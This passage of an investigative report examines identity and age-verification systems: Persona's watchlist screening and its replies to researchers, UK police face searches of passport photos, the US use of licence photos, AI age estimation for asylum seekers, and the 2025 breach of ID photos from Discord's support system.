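The software uses the results to assign risk labels. For example, it labels a user "High Risk" and recommends automatic rejection when it detects that the face in front of the camera may not be live. A separate part of the dashboard lets clients prepare suspicious activity reports for financial intelligence agencies.

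Persona advertises several of these features openly. Persona's *Watchlist Report*, a help page, describes a search of more than 200 sanctions and warning lists that requires only a name; birth date and country are optional. Clients can have the search repeated automatically to catch people added to a list later. Persona's *Watchlists*, a product page, offers to "evaluate whether your user resembles" a politically exposed or sanctioned person. It also says that some of the sources for political screening are Persona's own and cover "community, civil-society, and journalistic organizations". The page does not explain who qualifies, so a journalist or campaigner cannot tell from it whether they would be listed.

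### Persona's answers

Song emailed the researchers less than a day after they published. One of them, who goes by celeste and vmfunc, declined a private call and asked him to answer 18 questions in writing. The researchers' second post, *the watchers, pt. 2* (celeste, 2026), reproduces their ten emails in full and separates what outsiders can verify from what depends on Song's word. Song also supplied a signed declaration in support of his emails.

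| Concern | Persona's answer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Every user goes through 269 checks | The code lists every feature on sale, and no client uses all of them | The list of checks, but no client's settings |
| Software compares every selfie with politicians' faces | This happens only under three conditions | The feature is on sale; whether the conditions hold is not visible |
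| OpenAI has its own secret watchlist | The service searches public sanctions lists by name, birth date and country, and stores nothing | The service has been online since November 2023; its code and lists are private |
| Persona keeps faces for years | Three years is the maximum, and it deletes age-check data at once | Stated policies, but no servers |
| User data goes to financial intelligence agencies | Financial institutions file their own reports, and no OpenAI data goes to the agencies through Persona | The manuals describe filing with the client's credentials |
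| User data trains AI | It does not | Very little |

Persona's answer about the 269 checks is convincing, because software sold to thousands of companies normally contains features that any given company never switches on. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) also quotes Persona as saying that no client uses the full set. But users have no way to find out how many checks a particular client does use.

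#### The conditions for comparing faces

Song wrote that Persona's software may compare a user's face with a listed person's picture only if the client has turned the feature on, the user has seen and accepted a request for biometric consent, and the user's other details have already matched that person. If the software does require that match first, it never searches the whole database with a face. It compares the face only with pictures of the people whose details matched, which is close to a one-to-one comparison.

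The researchers' first post gave a very different impression. It told ChatGPT users that their selfie was being compared with "every politician, head of state, and their extended family tree", according to extracts that Giacomo, an Italian reader, passed on. Persona's product page partly supports Song, recommending portrait comparisons when "text matches aren't conclusive". The same page also lists a "portrait check" to find out whether a picture shows a sanctioned person, but doesn't mention a prior match for that check. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its servers enforce the conditions or leave them to the client.

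#### OpenAI's watchlist service

Public logs of web security certificates show that a service at openai-watchlistdb.withpersona.com has run since November 2023. According to celeste, this was 18 months before OpenAI publicly disclosed any identity verification requirement. Song described it as a separate copy of Persona's watchlist product, which OpenAI needed because of its size. He said the service had no biometric code, did not look for politically exposed persons and did not save the data it received.

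The three inputs Song named match those in Persona's public documentation, and "watchlist" is the product's name, so the innocent explanation is plausible. But it leaves unclear which lists are searched. Song referred to "sanctions and warning lists" and gave only the US Treasury's sanctions list as an example, while the standard product searches more than 200 lists unless the client narrows the selection.

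His answer also contains the clearest admission of risk scoring in the case. He explained that businesses often screen "unverified profiles" to give their compliance teams a general assessment of risk. OpenAI's users therefore underwent a sanctions check based on ordinary account details, even if they had never shown anyone a document. The vendor's own account documents this reuse, but it does not involve selfies or age checks, and the emails do not show what OpenAI's privacy policy told users at the time.

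#### Deletion and training

Song said that clients set the retention period, up to Persona's limit of three years, and that OpenAI's policy is one year. He wrote that for "sensitive use cases like age verification", Persona schedules deletion immediately after the check. OpenAI also uses Persona to confirm that some ChatGPT users are over 18, and Song did not make clear whether their data is kept for one year or deleted immediately. If clients control retention, immediate deletion depends on them at least as much as on Persona.

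Song wrote on X, "We do not use your data to train AI." He told the researchers that contracts allow clients to retain data only to meet legal or audit requirements or to combat fraud. This is more reassuring than YouTube's position, because Google's policy permits training and Persona's contracts apparently give no general permission for it. But training a fraud detector could count as combating fraud, and Yoti used forged documents to train one. Persona has published research on a model it adapted to identity documents to discover new kinds of forgery. The summary does not identify the source of the documents, which may well have been synthetic or licensed, so it does not contradict Song's statement.

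#### The open questions

By celeste's count, Song fully answered six of the 18 questions, partly answered three and left nine unanswered. Most of his answers were about OpenAI's watchlist service, the server and how long data is kept. Several of the gaps concern the checks that an ordinary user might go through:

- what makes a face a "suspicious entity";
- what two experimental models do with selfies and identity documents;
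- how often the software wrongly labels a live person "High Risk", and who approved the recommendation to reject them;
- whether users know that software may compare their faces with those of public figures;
- whether Persona has assessed its compliance with the Illinois biometrics law.

The other unanswered questions were about possible federal clients, how encryption keys are handled, Canadian reporting tools on a US government platform, and why the code blocked Ukraine alongside sanctioned countries. Song partly answered some questions, but he did not explain what personal data an AI assistant in the dashboard can see or when police can obtain records. He called some claims about Persona's capabilities "patently false", but did not say directly whether users learn about the full range of checks.

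The question about experimental models matters for the promise on training because a company that tests an unfinished model on real selfies is using them for research, even if it never trains on them. Persona may have a legitimate reason to say little about some of its checks, since a fraudster who knows what makes a face suspicious can evade them. Persona could still show the details to an independent auditor.

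According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Song said that his team was "absolutely slammed" and that Persona would answer the remaining questions once the team had time to answer accurately. Harris promised to link to a third part of the series when it came out, but he last updated his review on 25 February. No third part or independent audit appears to have followed.

### Reports to financial intelligence agencies

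The most alarming allegation, which DL News attributed to the researchers, was that Persona also sends the information people submit to verify themselves with OpenAI directly to government agencies. That information is usually a passport photo, a selfie and a short video. The evidence was code for filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, and similar reports with its Canadian counterpart, FINTRAC.

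The US bank regulator, the OCC, requires national banks to file such reports on transactions above $5,000 that they suspect involve money laundering, and financial institutions have had to file electronically since 2013. A company that sells compliance software to banks would naturally include the form. In Persona's system, an analyst investigates a case, fills in the report and files it from the dashboard or downloads it for manual filing. Persona's *Filing a SAR with Cases* tells clients to enter their own organisation's filing credentials, and Persona's *AML Case Management & SAR Filing Overview* tells those without credentials to request them from FinCEN's help desk.

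These manuals support Song's statement that the client makes the report and that Persona has no credentials of its own. He added that no data processed for OpenAI goes to either agency through Persona. The researchers could not verify this, though celeste considered it the most important statement in his reply. They also corrected the misunderstanding that the Canadian code names in the files refer to programmes for monitoring Persona's users. Project Legion targets money laundering through cannabis sales, and Project Shadow targets child sexual abuse material.

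The published code does not show an automatic feed of ChatGPT users' selfies to the government, which has been alleged and denied. The reporting feature is meant to let banks that use Persona file reports. Clients that use Persona for age checks are unlikely to file them, although Persona (2022) notes in a guide that any business or member of the public may do so.

### False alarms in a million screenings

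Watchlist screening can do harm even without a secret feed, because it mostly flags the wrong people. Song told the researchers that over 99% of hits on watchlists and lists of politically exposed persons are false. The software makes these errors because it has so little information to compare. Many people share a name, and some also share a country or birth date.

Suppose a platform screens a million users and 0.5% of them produce a hit. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but the scale is realistic, since a Persona case study quoted in Giacomo's extracts says that OpenAI "screens millions monthly". If each hit is a different person, Persona's figure gives:

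1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 people flagged

5,000 × 0.99 = 4,950 people wrongly flagged

At most 50 of the flagged people are really on a list. The software wrongly flags only about one in 200 innocent users, so most of them never notice anything. But listed people are so rare that the wrong flags still far outnumber the correct ones. If better matching cut the wrong flags by nine-tenths, to 495, while still finding all 50 listed people, about 91% of flags would still be wrong.

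The errors also affect some people far more than others. Song said that the 20 most troublesome watchlist entries cause more than 40% of false positives across Persona's clients. If the same pattern held in the example, those 20 entries would account for about 1,980 of the wrongly flagged people, or 99 per entry. Someone who shares a name with one of them is likely to be flagged again by the next company that screens them. Song said that a flagged bank customer can't open an account until somebody resolves the match.

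Persona offers face comparison as a remedy. If the picture on the list clearly shows a different person, the software can dismiss the hit without delay. Song claimed that this "can never hurt and only improve the experience". It probably would help most of the 4,950, but the claim goes too far. A chance resemblance could make a false match look more convincing, and an old photograph could lead the software to clear someone who is on the list. People would also have to submit to biometric processing because their name resembles a stranger's. In the example, the software would check at most 5,000 faces under Song's three conditions, compared with a million if it checked everyone.

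A member of the client's staff can also clear a false match by hand. Persona's *Dismissing Report matches* explains that the system records who dismissed the match, when and why, and that the same match does not return in later searches. This keeps the user from being flagged again for the same match at that company, but apparently not at others.

Persona says in its documentation that its reports are not consumer reports under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute the files that background-check companies hold on them. Persona also forbids clients to use the reports for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs, benefits or housing. If Persona's reading of the law is correct, a user whom a chat service wrongly restricts cannot use the Act to see the report or challenge a flag in it.

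### Why reuse is a matter of settings

In a 2023 interview with Visa, Persona's founders described their product as a "configurable, unified identity platform". The menu on Persona's website lists age assurance as one use, alongside anti-money-laundering compliance and background checks. Persona's reports include watchlists, adverse media and social media lookup. A client builds its own procedure from these parts and can change it later.

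An age check based on an identity document already collects the name, birth date and country that Persona's watchlist search uses. A client could therefore screen its users against sanctions lists by adding a report to the procedure, and users would see the same request for a document and a selfie as before. This comes close to Koops's definition of function creep, because a small change in a dashboard turns an age check into a risk assessment without giving users an occasion to object.

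A check that only estimates age from a face is harder to convert this way because it does not produce a name, although the platform could supply one from the account. Blurring a document would also help if it happened before any software read the name. Discord did not say in its notice when the blurring took place.

Immediate deletion offers little protection against risk scoring. According to the case study that Giacomo quoted, Persona screens over 99% of OpenAI's users "behind the scenes in seconds", so a search can finish long before even the fastest deletion. The client may then keep a risk label after the images are gone. Deletion does make the images less likely to be stolen or later used for training, but preventing a watchlist search requires restricting what the client may run during the check.

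Persona says it has some restrictions of that kind. According to Song, clients can use many of the more sensitive checks only after Persona's compliance team has reviewed their purpose and consent arrangements. In Europe, a client would also need a legal basis for the extra screening. Some clients have a real reason for it. Song pointed out that companies outside finance screen for sanctions because of related laws and the risk to their reputation. But users can't see which reports a client has switched on. Persona could publish that list for each age-check client without revealing how its fraud detection works.

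### What fraud prevention gains

There is a good case for running age checks and fraud checks on one platform. Someone trying to get past an age check may borrow an adult's document, hold up a photograph or show the camera an artificial face. Bank fraudsters use the same tricks, so software trained to detect them in one setting is useful in the other.

Many of the best signs of fraud come from comparing users with each other. A brochure by Persona (2022) describes a tool that links accounts through similar images, and its example shows 8,000 accounts with the same device fingerprint and internet address. Entrust's *Biometric Verification* advertises a rival tool that compares each new selfie with faces a client has already seen. According to Plaid, another identity-check company, this works because many AI-generated faces fail liveness checks and fraudsters often reuse the ones that pass.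 An adult who sold verified accounts to children would also use the same face repeatedly, and a system that judged each selfie separately would miss the repetition.

However, a company can recognise a returning face only if it has kept the image or a face template, so immediate deletion gives up part of this protection. Song's slides for the Federal Trade Commission, in *Age Verification*, recommend collecting the minimum data and rechecking that an account still has the same owner when its behaviour looks unusual. Both aims are sensible, but rechecking usually requires keeping some data from the original check.

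Keeping a face for comparison may be worth the risk for a bank account, where fraud can cost someone their savings. It is harder to justify for a chat room, because some teenagers will get in whatever the platform does, and the stored faces would belong mostly to adults who did nothing wrong. A client could reasonably choose stronger fraud checks for the bank and immediate deletion for the chat room. Persona's platform allows those choices, but it also allows worse ones.

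In July 2026 Persona published a design called Relay, which is meant to keep the company from building up a log of visits to websites that use its checks. A website would identify itself to get credentials from Persona and redeem them anonymously later, so Persona could charge for each check without being able to tell which website it was for. In the published summary, Persona does not claim that Relay reduces what users have to show.

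## How government ID photos came to be used for face searches

Persona says its software compares a user's face with a listed person's picture only after other details have matched. British police can request a face search without a prior match, and the search covers tens of millions of photos that people supplied to get a passport or visa. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, is responsible for both the photos and policing. It allowed these searches for more than five years before publishing any rules for them.

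### How police gained access to passport photos

His Majesty's Passport Office stores each applicant's photo with their name and date of birth. The Home Office's staff guidance, *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations*, lists the purposes as a secure passport system, border security and "other purposes ancillary to the issuance and cancellation of passports". It does not list searching for crime suspects. The Passport Office keeps the data for 80 years, according to a Home Office (2025) consultation on police use of facial recognition, so a child's passport photo could remain searchable into their old age.

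The searches began under an informal arrangement. Police sent images to the Passport Office, which decided case by case whether to run a search. Wilding and Hymas made this public in January 2024 in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*. They used freedom of information requests to trace the practice back to at least 2019. The Home Office told them it ran such searches only for the most serious offences. But three months earlier, policing minister Chris Philp had announced plans to use passport photos to identify suspects in all burglaries, thefts and shoplifting.

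Campaigners obtained more figures in 2025. Privacy International's *Revealed* gives these counts of police searches:

| Period | Passport photos | Immigration photos |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | Not given |
| 2023 | 417 | 16 |
| 2024 | 377 (January to October) | 102 |
| 2025 | Not given | 34 (January to mid-May) |

The passport figures come from 31 police forces. Wilding and Boffey, in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, reported a higher total of more than a thousand passport searches in two years, and 110 requests for immigration searches in 2024. The missing forces and months may explain the gap. Local records don't help much to settle this, since Greater Manchester Police (2025) said in response to one request that it had no policy on these checks and would have to contact every officer to count them.

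These numbers are small compared with the 138,720 face searches of custody photos that forces ran on the Police National Database in 2023. Passport searches added only about 0.3% to that total. But the custody database holds around 20 million photos, mostly of people police have arrested, while the passport database holds 58 million searchable photos and the immigration database an estimated 92 million. Each search of the passport or immigration database therefore compares the suspect with far more people who have never given police a reason to look at them.

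In internal documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, officials concluded that the passport searches were "not high risk" and "not controversial". The officials also noted that they had not asked the data protection regulator, the ICO, for advice.

### The policy and its legal basis

Privacy International and another campaign group, Big Brother Watch, threatened legal action in 2025. The Home Office replied that it was working on a policy, which it published on 15 September that year (Home Office, 2025). The policy was the first public set of conditions for the searches, although Parliament had still not voted on them.

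Under the current version, from April 2026, police must first try their own databases and every other reasonable way of identifying the person. An officer, normally of at least inspector rank, must approve the request, and the search must concern national security, a serious risk to life or a serious crime. Any sexual offence counts as serious. Other offences count if they could normally bring a prison sentence of at least two years and also involve violence, grooming, online crime or the prospect of substantial financial gain, so most shoplifting would not qualify.

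The Home Office relies on section 21 of the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 and regulations on sharing biometric data to let police use immigration photos. For passport photos, it relies on common law powers and the Royal Prerogative, powers that ministers hold without an Act of Parliament. Police use of foreign nationals' photos therefore has a more explicit statutory basis than police use of British citizens' photos.

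David Davis, a Conservative MP, told Wilding and Hymas that people had not provided their data for these purposes and that there was "no explicit legislative basis" for the technology. Big Brother Watch (2026) argues that searching population-wide databases is probably unlawful. It cites *S and Marper v UK*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the blanket retention of biometric and DNA data from people without convictions. The comparison is imperfect, because the Passport Office has its own reason to keep the photos whether or not police search them. The objection that people could not foresee the searches seems stronger, because human rights law requires an interference with privacy to be in accordance with the law, and before September 2025 passport applicants had no published rule to consult.

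The government argues that the searches are rare, are a last resort and help solve serious crimes. The Metropolitan Police told Wilding and Hymas that facial recognition had significantly helped investigations into murder, rape and assault, but did not say how many of these investigations depended on a passport photo. In an ICO survey cited by the Home Office, 68% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching passport photos. Public support does not remove the need for a law, and the ICO (2026) has said that more specific legislation would be valuable.

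### Plans for wider access

Home Office staff currently run the searches, which limits how many police can request. In its December 2025 consultation, the department raised the possibility of letting police systems search passport and immigration photos directly when police records don't identify someone. It asked whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve each search. The Home Office and police are building a national system, the Strategic Facial Matcher. Wilding and Boffey report that it will be able to search custody and immigration photos.

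In *Passports*, a written answer she gave as policing minister, Jones (2026) said that passport photos were not going into databases for live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by. Her answer does not rule out many more searches of recorded images.

Driving licence photos could be the next to be used for face searches. The Home Office has told Parliament that police investigations involved no face searches of the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency's database. But clause 95 of the Crime and Policing Bill, as it stood in February 2026, would let ministers make regulations giving police digital access to licence records for "purposes relating to policing or law enforcement". Big Brother Watch fears that this would open the photos to face searches. The clause is an example of how a statute can weaken protection, because its wording is much broader than the serious-crime test in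 the passport policy.

The Home Office also searches the photos for its own purposes. In August, the Home Office (2026) issued staff guidance that lets officers request searches for immigration, nationality and customs matters, or to find out whether someone has acted unlawfully or obtained something they were not entitled to. One passage limits searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life, but a later list of permitted purposes is much longer. Some teams can search immigration photos directly, while requests for passport photos still go through the Passport Office.

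On 4 November 2026 the government said it would legislate. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statutory framework for police and other public bodies, with an independent oversight body. That body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The latter announcement focuses on live cameras and does not mention passport photos. The oversight body can enforce limits on passport searches only if the new law or its code includes them.

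### Driver's licence photos in the United States

Driver's licence photos in the United States came to be used for face searches in a similar way, but a federal law already covered them. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts the release of licence records, including photos, but exempts government agencies, including police, that need them to carry out their functions. State licensing agencies later adopted face recognition to catch people applying under several names. Once the agencies could search the photos for fraud, police could ask for searches to identify suspects.

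Agreements between agencies then extended the practice. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that an FBI unit could request searches of licence photos in 21 states. Records that Georgetown University researchers obtained that year showed that immigration agents had requested searches in Utah, Vermont and Washington. All three states allowed undocumented immigrants to drive legally, so those who applied to do so had given the state a photo that could help immigration agents deport them.

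The American exemption shows that having a law may not be enough to limit face searches. Congress wrote it in 1994 to cover the release of individual records, before states could easily compare one face with millions of others, but it came to permit those mass comparisons too.

### How a search produces wrong matches

A one-to-many search of passport photos works roughly like this:

1. Police send a "probe" image of the person they want to identify, such as a still from a security camera.
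2. Software finds the face in the image and computes a face template from it.
3. The software compares that template with the template of every photo in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It drops the pairs that score below a chosen threshold and ranks the rest as candidates.
5. At least two members of Home Office staff compare the pictures by eye and decide whether any candidate is the right person.
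6. If they confirm a match, police may receive the person's name, date of birth, nationality, sex marker and passport number, and sometimes their last known address.

The threshold largely determines how many wrong people a search returns, because it sets the false match rate *f* in the formula *N* × *f*. At the illustrative rate of one in a million, a search of the 58 million passport photos would return 58 wrong candidates, and a search of the 92 million immigration photos would return 92. If the wanted person has a passport and the software finds them, one of the 59 passport candidates is correct. If they have never held a British passport, all 58 are wrong, and the top candidate is the person in the database who looks most like them.

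A higher threshold reduces *f*. The chance that a search returns at least one wrong person is approximately 1 − *e*^(−*Nf*). To bring this chance below 10% for passport photos, the software could wrongly match no more than about one in 550 million pairs of strangers. A threshold that strict would miss more genuine matches, especially when the probe is a blurred still.

Police have an incentive to choose a lower threshold. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes how forces lobbied to search custody photos at a lower threshold because it gave them more possible matches, although they knew it increased bias. Tests have repeatedly shown that women and people of colour are more likely to be wrongly matched at low thresholds. The simple formula uses one average rate for *f*, so it leaves out this difference. If *f* is ten times higher for one group, each innocent member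 of that group is ten times as likely to appear on the list.

Human review is the safeguard at this stage. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly accept 5% of the lookalikes. One reviewer would let through about three of the 58. If two reviewers both had to accept a match, and they made their mistakes independently, about one lookalike would get through in every seven searches. But the reviewers look at the same two pictures, so a close resemblance that fools one is likely to fool the other. A larger database also contains closer resemblances. The Home Office warns police that its staff's assessment is not an expert opinion.

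Errors of this kind in searches of other databases have already led to arrests. South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man it had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd on a list of suggested matches. Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, spent ten hours in a cell over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. The software had matched the suspect with a custody photo of Choudhury, which police had kept after releasing him without charge in 2021. In both cases, officers had the chance to look at the pictures before the arrest.

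The number of wrong candidates also grows with the number of searches. If each of the 417 passport searches in 2023 had returned 58 wrong candidates, staff would have had about 24,000 lookalikes to reject. If direct access raised the number of passport searches to a tenth of the 252,798 custody-photo searches that police ran in 2024, staff would have almost 1.5 million lookalikes to reject each year.

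### Whether private age-check data could follow

On the available evidence, age-check data could technically enter a state face search, but the Home Office's policies, the released search counts and the investigations described above contain no confirmed case of this. That is weak reassurance, because those sources mostly concern photos that the government already held and would be unlikely to reveal such a case.

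The state could use selfies from online checks for face searches in two ways. It could obtain a company's whole collection of faces and search it, as it does with passport photos. This would require a bulk transfer or direct access to the company's systems, and it would be hard to justify as necessary and proportionate under British or European law. It would be easier to obtain one person's selfie and compare it with passport photos. The passport policy accepts images from "unsupervised camera sources", including "other devices", and its definition of serious crime covers grooming and online criminality. In those cases, a suspect may have shown their face to a platform or its vendor. If the company still had the selfie, police could ask the Passport Office whose it was.

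Purpose limitation would probably not prevent this. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has an exemption for preventing or detecting crime and for catching or prosecuting offenders. The exemption lifts the purpose limitation rule, and some duties to inform people, to the extent that following them would be likely to prejudice those aims. The company still needs a lawful basis for handing over the data. The exemption allows disclosure but doesn't require it, so if the company refuses, police need a court order or another legal power.

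In the United States, an agency can often start with an administrative subpoena, a demand it issues without first asking a judge. The company or the user can challenge it in court, but a user who never hears about it can't. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can use such a subpoena to get basic subscriber details, such as a name, an address and connection records, from a communications provider. They generally need a warrant for the content of messages.

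*The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had sent Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord hundreds of subpoenas over the preceding months. The department demanded account details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers to identify the people behind accounts that criticised or tracked immigration agents. The reporting did not show the companies handing over age-check selfies or documents.

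Age checks could make such a demand yield much more, because a platform that has kept an identity document can supply a legal name and a face rather than just a throwaway email address. The demand can also go to the vendor. Persona denies working with federal agencies, but a company can be subpoenaed without having a government contract. Some vendors offer tools for retracing past checks, which could make it easier to comply. If neither the platform nor the vendor kept the evidence, a subpoena cannot recover it, though it might still reveal that a check took place and when.

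A state agency may learn about an identity check without demanding any data, because some checks confirm the number on a passport or licence with the agency that issued it. From the query, the agency learns that someone presented the document at a particular time and, depending on the design, which company asked. A query that names a pornography site reveals far more than one from a vendor that serves many industries. The agency would receive this record even if the vendor deleted every image immediately. Checks that estimate age from a face alone do not create such a record.

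### Age estimation at the border

The British government also plans to use face age estimation, the technique behind many website age checks, on asylum seekers. An officer would photograph a person at the border and software would estimate their age from that photo, so the plan reuses the technique but not the selfies people gave to websites. The Home Office is testing the technology throughout 2026 and intends to introduce it in 2027. Bunn (2026) reported in *Asylum seekers' ages to be checked using AI tool* that the Home Office awarded a £322,000 contract for the algorithm to Akhter Computers, an IT company in Essex.

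The government's strongest argument is that officials often get ages wrong now. Many people arrive without documents, and officers make an initial decision based largely on appearance and behaviour. Between July and December 2025, they assessed 1,885 people as adults, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Later assessments found that 17% of them, or about 320, were children. The true figure may be higher because only slightly more than half had a full assessment. Adults wrongly assessed as children can be placed in accommodation with children.

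When the minister Angela Eagle announced the plan in July 2025, she called age estimation the "most cost-effective" option, according to EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*. The Home Office describes age estimation as a supplementary tool for immigration officers and says it will treat people as children where doubt remains, until a local authority has assessed them further.

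Critics doubt that the software will improve these decisions. A leaked Home Office evaluation showed that the systems it tested regularly mistook children for adults, according to Ars Technica's *The UK will scan asylum-seekers’ faces for age checks* (2026). The evaluation also appeared to show serious bias affecting the largest group of migrants whose ages were assessed in 2025. Human Rights Watch said in *UK* (2026) that it had joined 62 other groups in asking the government to stop, citing discrimination, inaccuracy, privacy and a lack of transparency. The British Association of Social Workers, whose members carry out full age assessments, predicted "major safeguarding mistakes", Local Government Lawyer reported.

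The method that makes age estimation workable online is also hard to apply to asylum cases. A website can set its challenge age at 25 and let a 21-year-old who fails show a passport instead, but asylum seekers whose age is in dispute usually have no document to show. If the Home Office treated everyone with an estimated age below 25 as a possible child, the software would settle few of the difficult cases. If it set the limit close to 18, an average error of around 2.5 years would cause many 16- and 17-year-olds to be classified as adults. Officers may also give the software's estimate more weight than an "additional" tool deserves.

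A border agency could still benefit from age-check selfies without receiving any of the photos, if it bought a model that a developer had trained on them. There is no evidence that this happened with the algorithm the Home Office is buying. But outsiders would struggle to rule it out across the industry, because some vendors refuse to say where the faces in their training data came from.

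## How Discord's age appeals led to stolen ID photos

In September 2025, people stole ID photos from Discord by getting into the system its support staff used to answer users. Discord's policy was to delete documents from its main age check once it had confirmed a user's age, but the stolen photos came from appeals, in which people who disputed a decision about their age sent their documents to customer support.

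### The break-in

Discord blamed a "compromised vendor device" in its *Notice of Data Incident*, a letter to affected users that it filed with Massachusetts. Discord said the intruder first got in between 20 and 22 September, and that it removed them on the 22nd. On the 25th, it discovered that the intruder had reached users' data. Ransom negotiations began that day, according to Windows Central's *Hackers infiltrate Discord's ID checks, and it's bad news*, so Discord may have learned of the theft from the thieves. They asked for $5 million and then $3.5 million, and Discord refused to pay.

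Discord announced the breach on 3 October and at first mentioned only a "small number" of ID images. On 9 October, Discord raised this to approximately 70,000 users and named the vendor as 5CA, a customer service contractor (*Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service*, 2025). The attackers could also reach the rest of a user's support record, which might include a name, username, birth date, address, phone number, IP address, the last four digits of a payment card, and everything the user had written to support. Discord said the attackers did not get passwords, full card numbers or users' ordinary messages.

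The attackers said they had used the account of a support agent at an outsourcing company and had stayed in the system for 58 hours, according to Techlomedia's *Hackers claim Discord breach affecting 5.5 million users, company pushes back* (2025). They also said a support tool called Zenbar let them look up phone numbers and turn off users' multi-factor authentication. Discord has not confirmed these claims, though 58 hours fits the dates in its letter.

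5CA rejected the blame. In statements quoted by Bitdefender, it said that it had not been hacked, that the incident had happened outside its systems and might have resulted from "human error", and that it had "not handled any government-issued IDs for this client". Part of the dispute may be about whose system the attackers entered. In its letter, Discord calls the system "our customer service platform", and an attacker with a contractor's login could have entered it without breaking into 5CA's own systems. But 5CA's denial that it handled IDs contradicts Discord's statement that its vendor used the photos to review appeals. No published investigation appears to have settled this point.

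Discord also said that this "was not a breach of Discord". That is true only in the sense that the attackers got in through a contractor; the photos were in Discord's own support platform.

### How many photos the attackers took

The attackers claimed to have IDs from far more than the 70,000 users Discord reported. They said they had 1.6 terabytes of data from 8.4 million support tickets and 5.5 million users, including about 521,000 age-verification tickets, Cyber Daily reported. They admitted that they did not know how many of these tickets contained an ID. Elsewhere they claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord called the larger numbers incorrect and part of an attempt to extort money, in a statement quoted in Computing's *Discord admits compromise of 70,000 Online Safety Act proof-of-age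 IDs*.

The figures count different things, since one user can send several photos and a ticket about age may contain none. Even so, 2 million photos would mean nearly four for every age-verification ticket. The attackers said they took 1.5 terabytes of attachments, so that many photos could average at most 0.75 megabytes each, even if there were no other attachments. That is possible with compressed images, but the 2 million figure looks like an exaggeration.

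State filings provide another rough check on how many IDs were stolen. Discord reported at least 1,425 affected people in Texas, according to Claim Depot's *Discord Data Breach Exposes Goventment ID Numbers*. US states generally require companies to report breaches of sensitive details like licence numbers, but not of email addresses alone. Texas has about 9% of the US population, so an even spread would mean roughly 16,000 people nationwide. That is compatible with 70,000 worldwide and hard to reconcile with millions of IDs, but it is not independent evidence, because Discord supplied both numbers. The figure in Information Age's *Discord breach hits 68,000 Australians* is probably not a count of ID photos, since that would leave only about 2,000 for the rest of the world.

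404 Media reported in *The Discord Hack is Every User's Worst Nightmare* that the attackers posted some of the stolen data on Telegram, and that a source with knowledge of the breach confirmed it was genuine. Discord told users in its letter that it had no evidence of misuse that might harm them. That statement is hard to reconcile with the attackers publishing people's IDs to support a ransom demand.

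### Two ways to prove the same age

In 2025, users in countries with age-check laws could prove their age to Discord with a face scan or an identity document. Discord said that "the scan of your ID is deleted upon verification", as Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* noted. Users who were wrongly refused could ask Discord's Trust & Safety team to review the decision, and their requests went into the ordinary support system.

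Allen (2025), in *Discord Security Incident*, confirmed this split from the vendor's side. His organisation, the Age Check Certification Scheme, had certified k-ID, the company that coordinated Discord's checks. He found that nobody had breached k-ID, that it never stored ID documents, and that Discord's complaints "were not referred back" to it. He has an interest in clearing a company his organisation certified, but critics such as EFF (2026) also traced the breach to Discord routing ID uploads through its general ticketing system.

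On an older help page, Discord told users locked out as under age to appeal by photographing themselves holding a photo ID and a piece of paper with their full username, then sending the picture through the support form.

| | Main age check | Appeal through support |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sent | A face scan, or a document with a selfie | A photo of themselves with their ID and username |
| Who examined it | A specialist vendor's software | Support staff, including a contractor's, by Discord's account |
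| Where it went | A system built for age checks | A general ticketing system, with billing questions and complaints |
| Link to the account | The vendor returned an age result | The username was in the picture |
| Stated retention | Deletion after verification | None in Discord's statements on the breach |
| Outside certification | Yes, for k-ID | None from the scheme that certified k-ID |

The appeal therefore undid most of the main check's protections. Many people use Discord under a pseudonym, and one appeal photo could link that pseudonym to a face, a legal name and often a home address. Information Age reported that the sample the hackers posted included selfies of users holding their IDs.

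Online safety laws were probably not responsible for all the stolen photos. The older help page was about the minimum age for having a Discord account, which the company already enforced through reports of under-age users. Discord said only that the 70,000 photos came from "age-related appeals" and did not break them down by country or type of dispute, although Computing's headline calls them all "Online Safety Act proof-of-age IDs".

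### How a 2% error rate fills a support system

Even an accurate age check can produce a large collection of documents. Suppose a million adults take a face check and the software wrongly refuses 2% of them:

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 adults

If uploading an ID is the only way to appeal, up to 20,000 wrongly refused adults have to send one. The platform could still truthfully advertise that 98% of adults passed without showing a document. Some of the 20,000 will give up, but some children whom the software correctly refused will also appeal and upload documents.

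How many photos a thief can steal depends on how long the platform keeps them. If a million adults take the check every month and they all behave as in the example, the support system receives about 667 documents a day. The number in storage at any moment is the daily arrivals multiplied by the retention period in days:

- if staff delete each photo after three days, about 667 × 3 = 2,000;
- if they keep each photo for a year, about 667 × 365 = 243,000.

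Halving the error rate would halve both totals, while cutting retention from a year to three days would reduce the total by more than 99%, even with the same software.

The 2% is only an illustration, and the real share can be much higher with a challenge age of 25. If a fifth of the million adults were aged 18 to 24, even a perfectly accurate estimator would turn away 200,000 people. EFF also argues that face estimation is especially unreliable for people of color, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities, so these groups would have to send in documents more often and would be more exposed in a breach.

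### Whether anyone needs to keep the image

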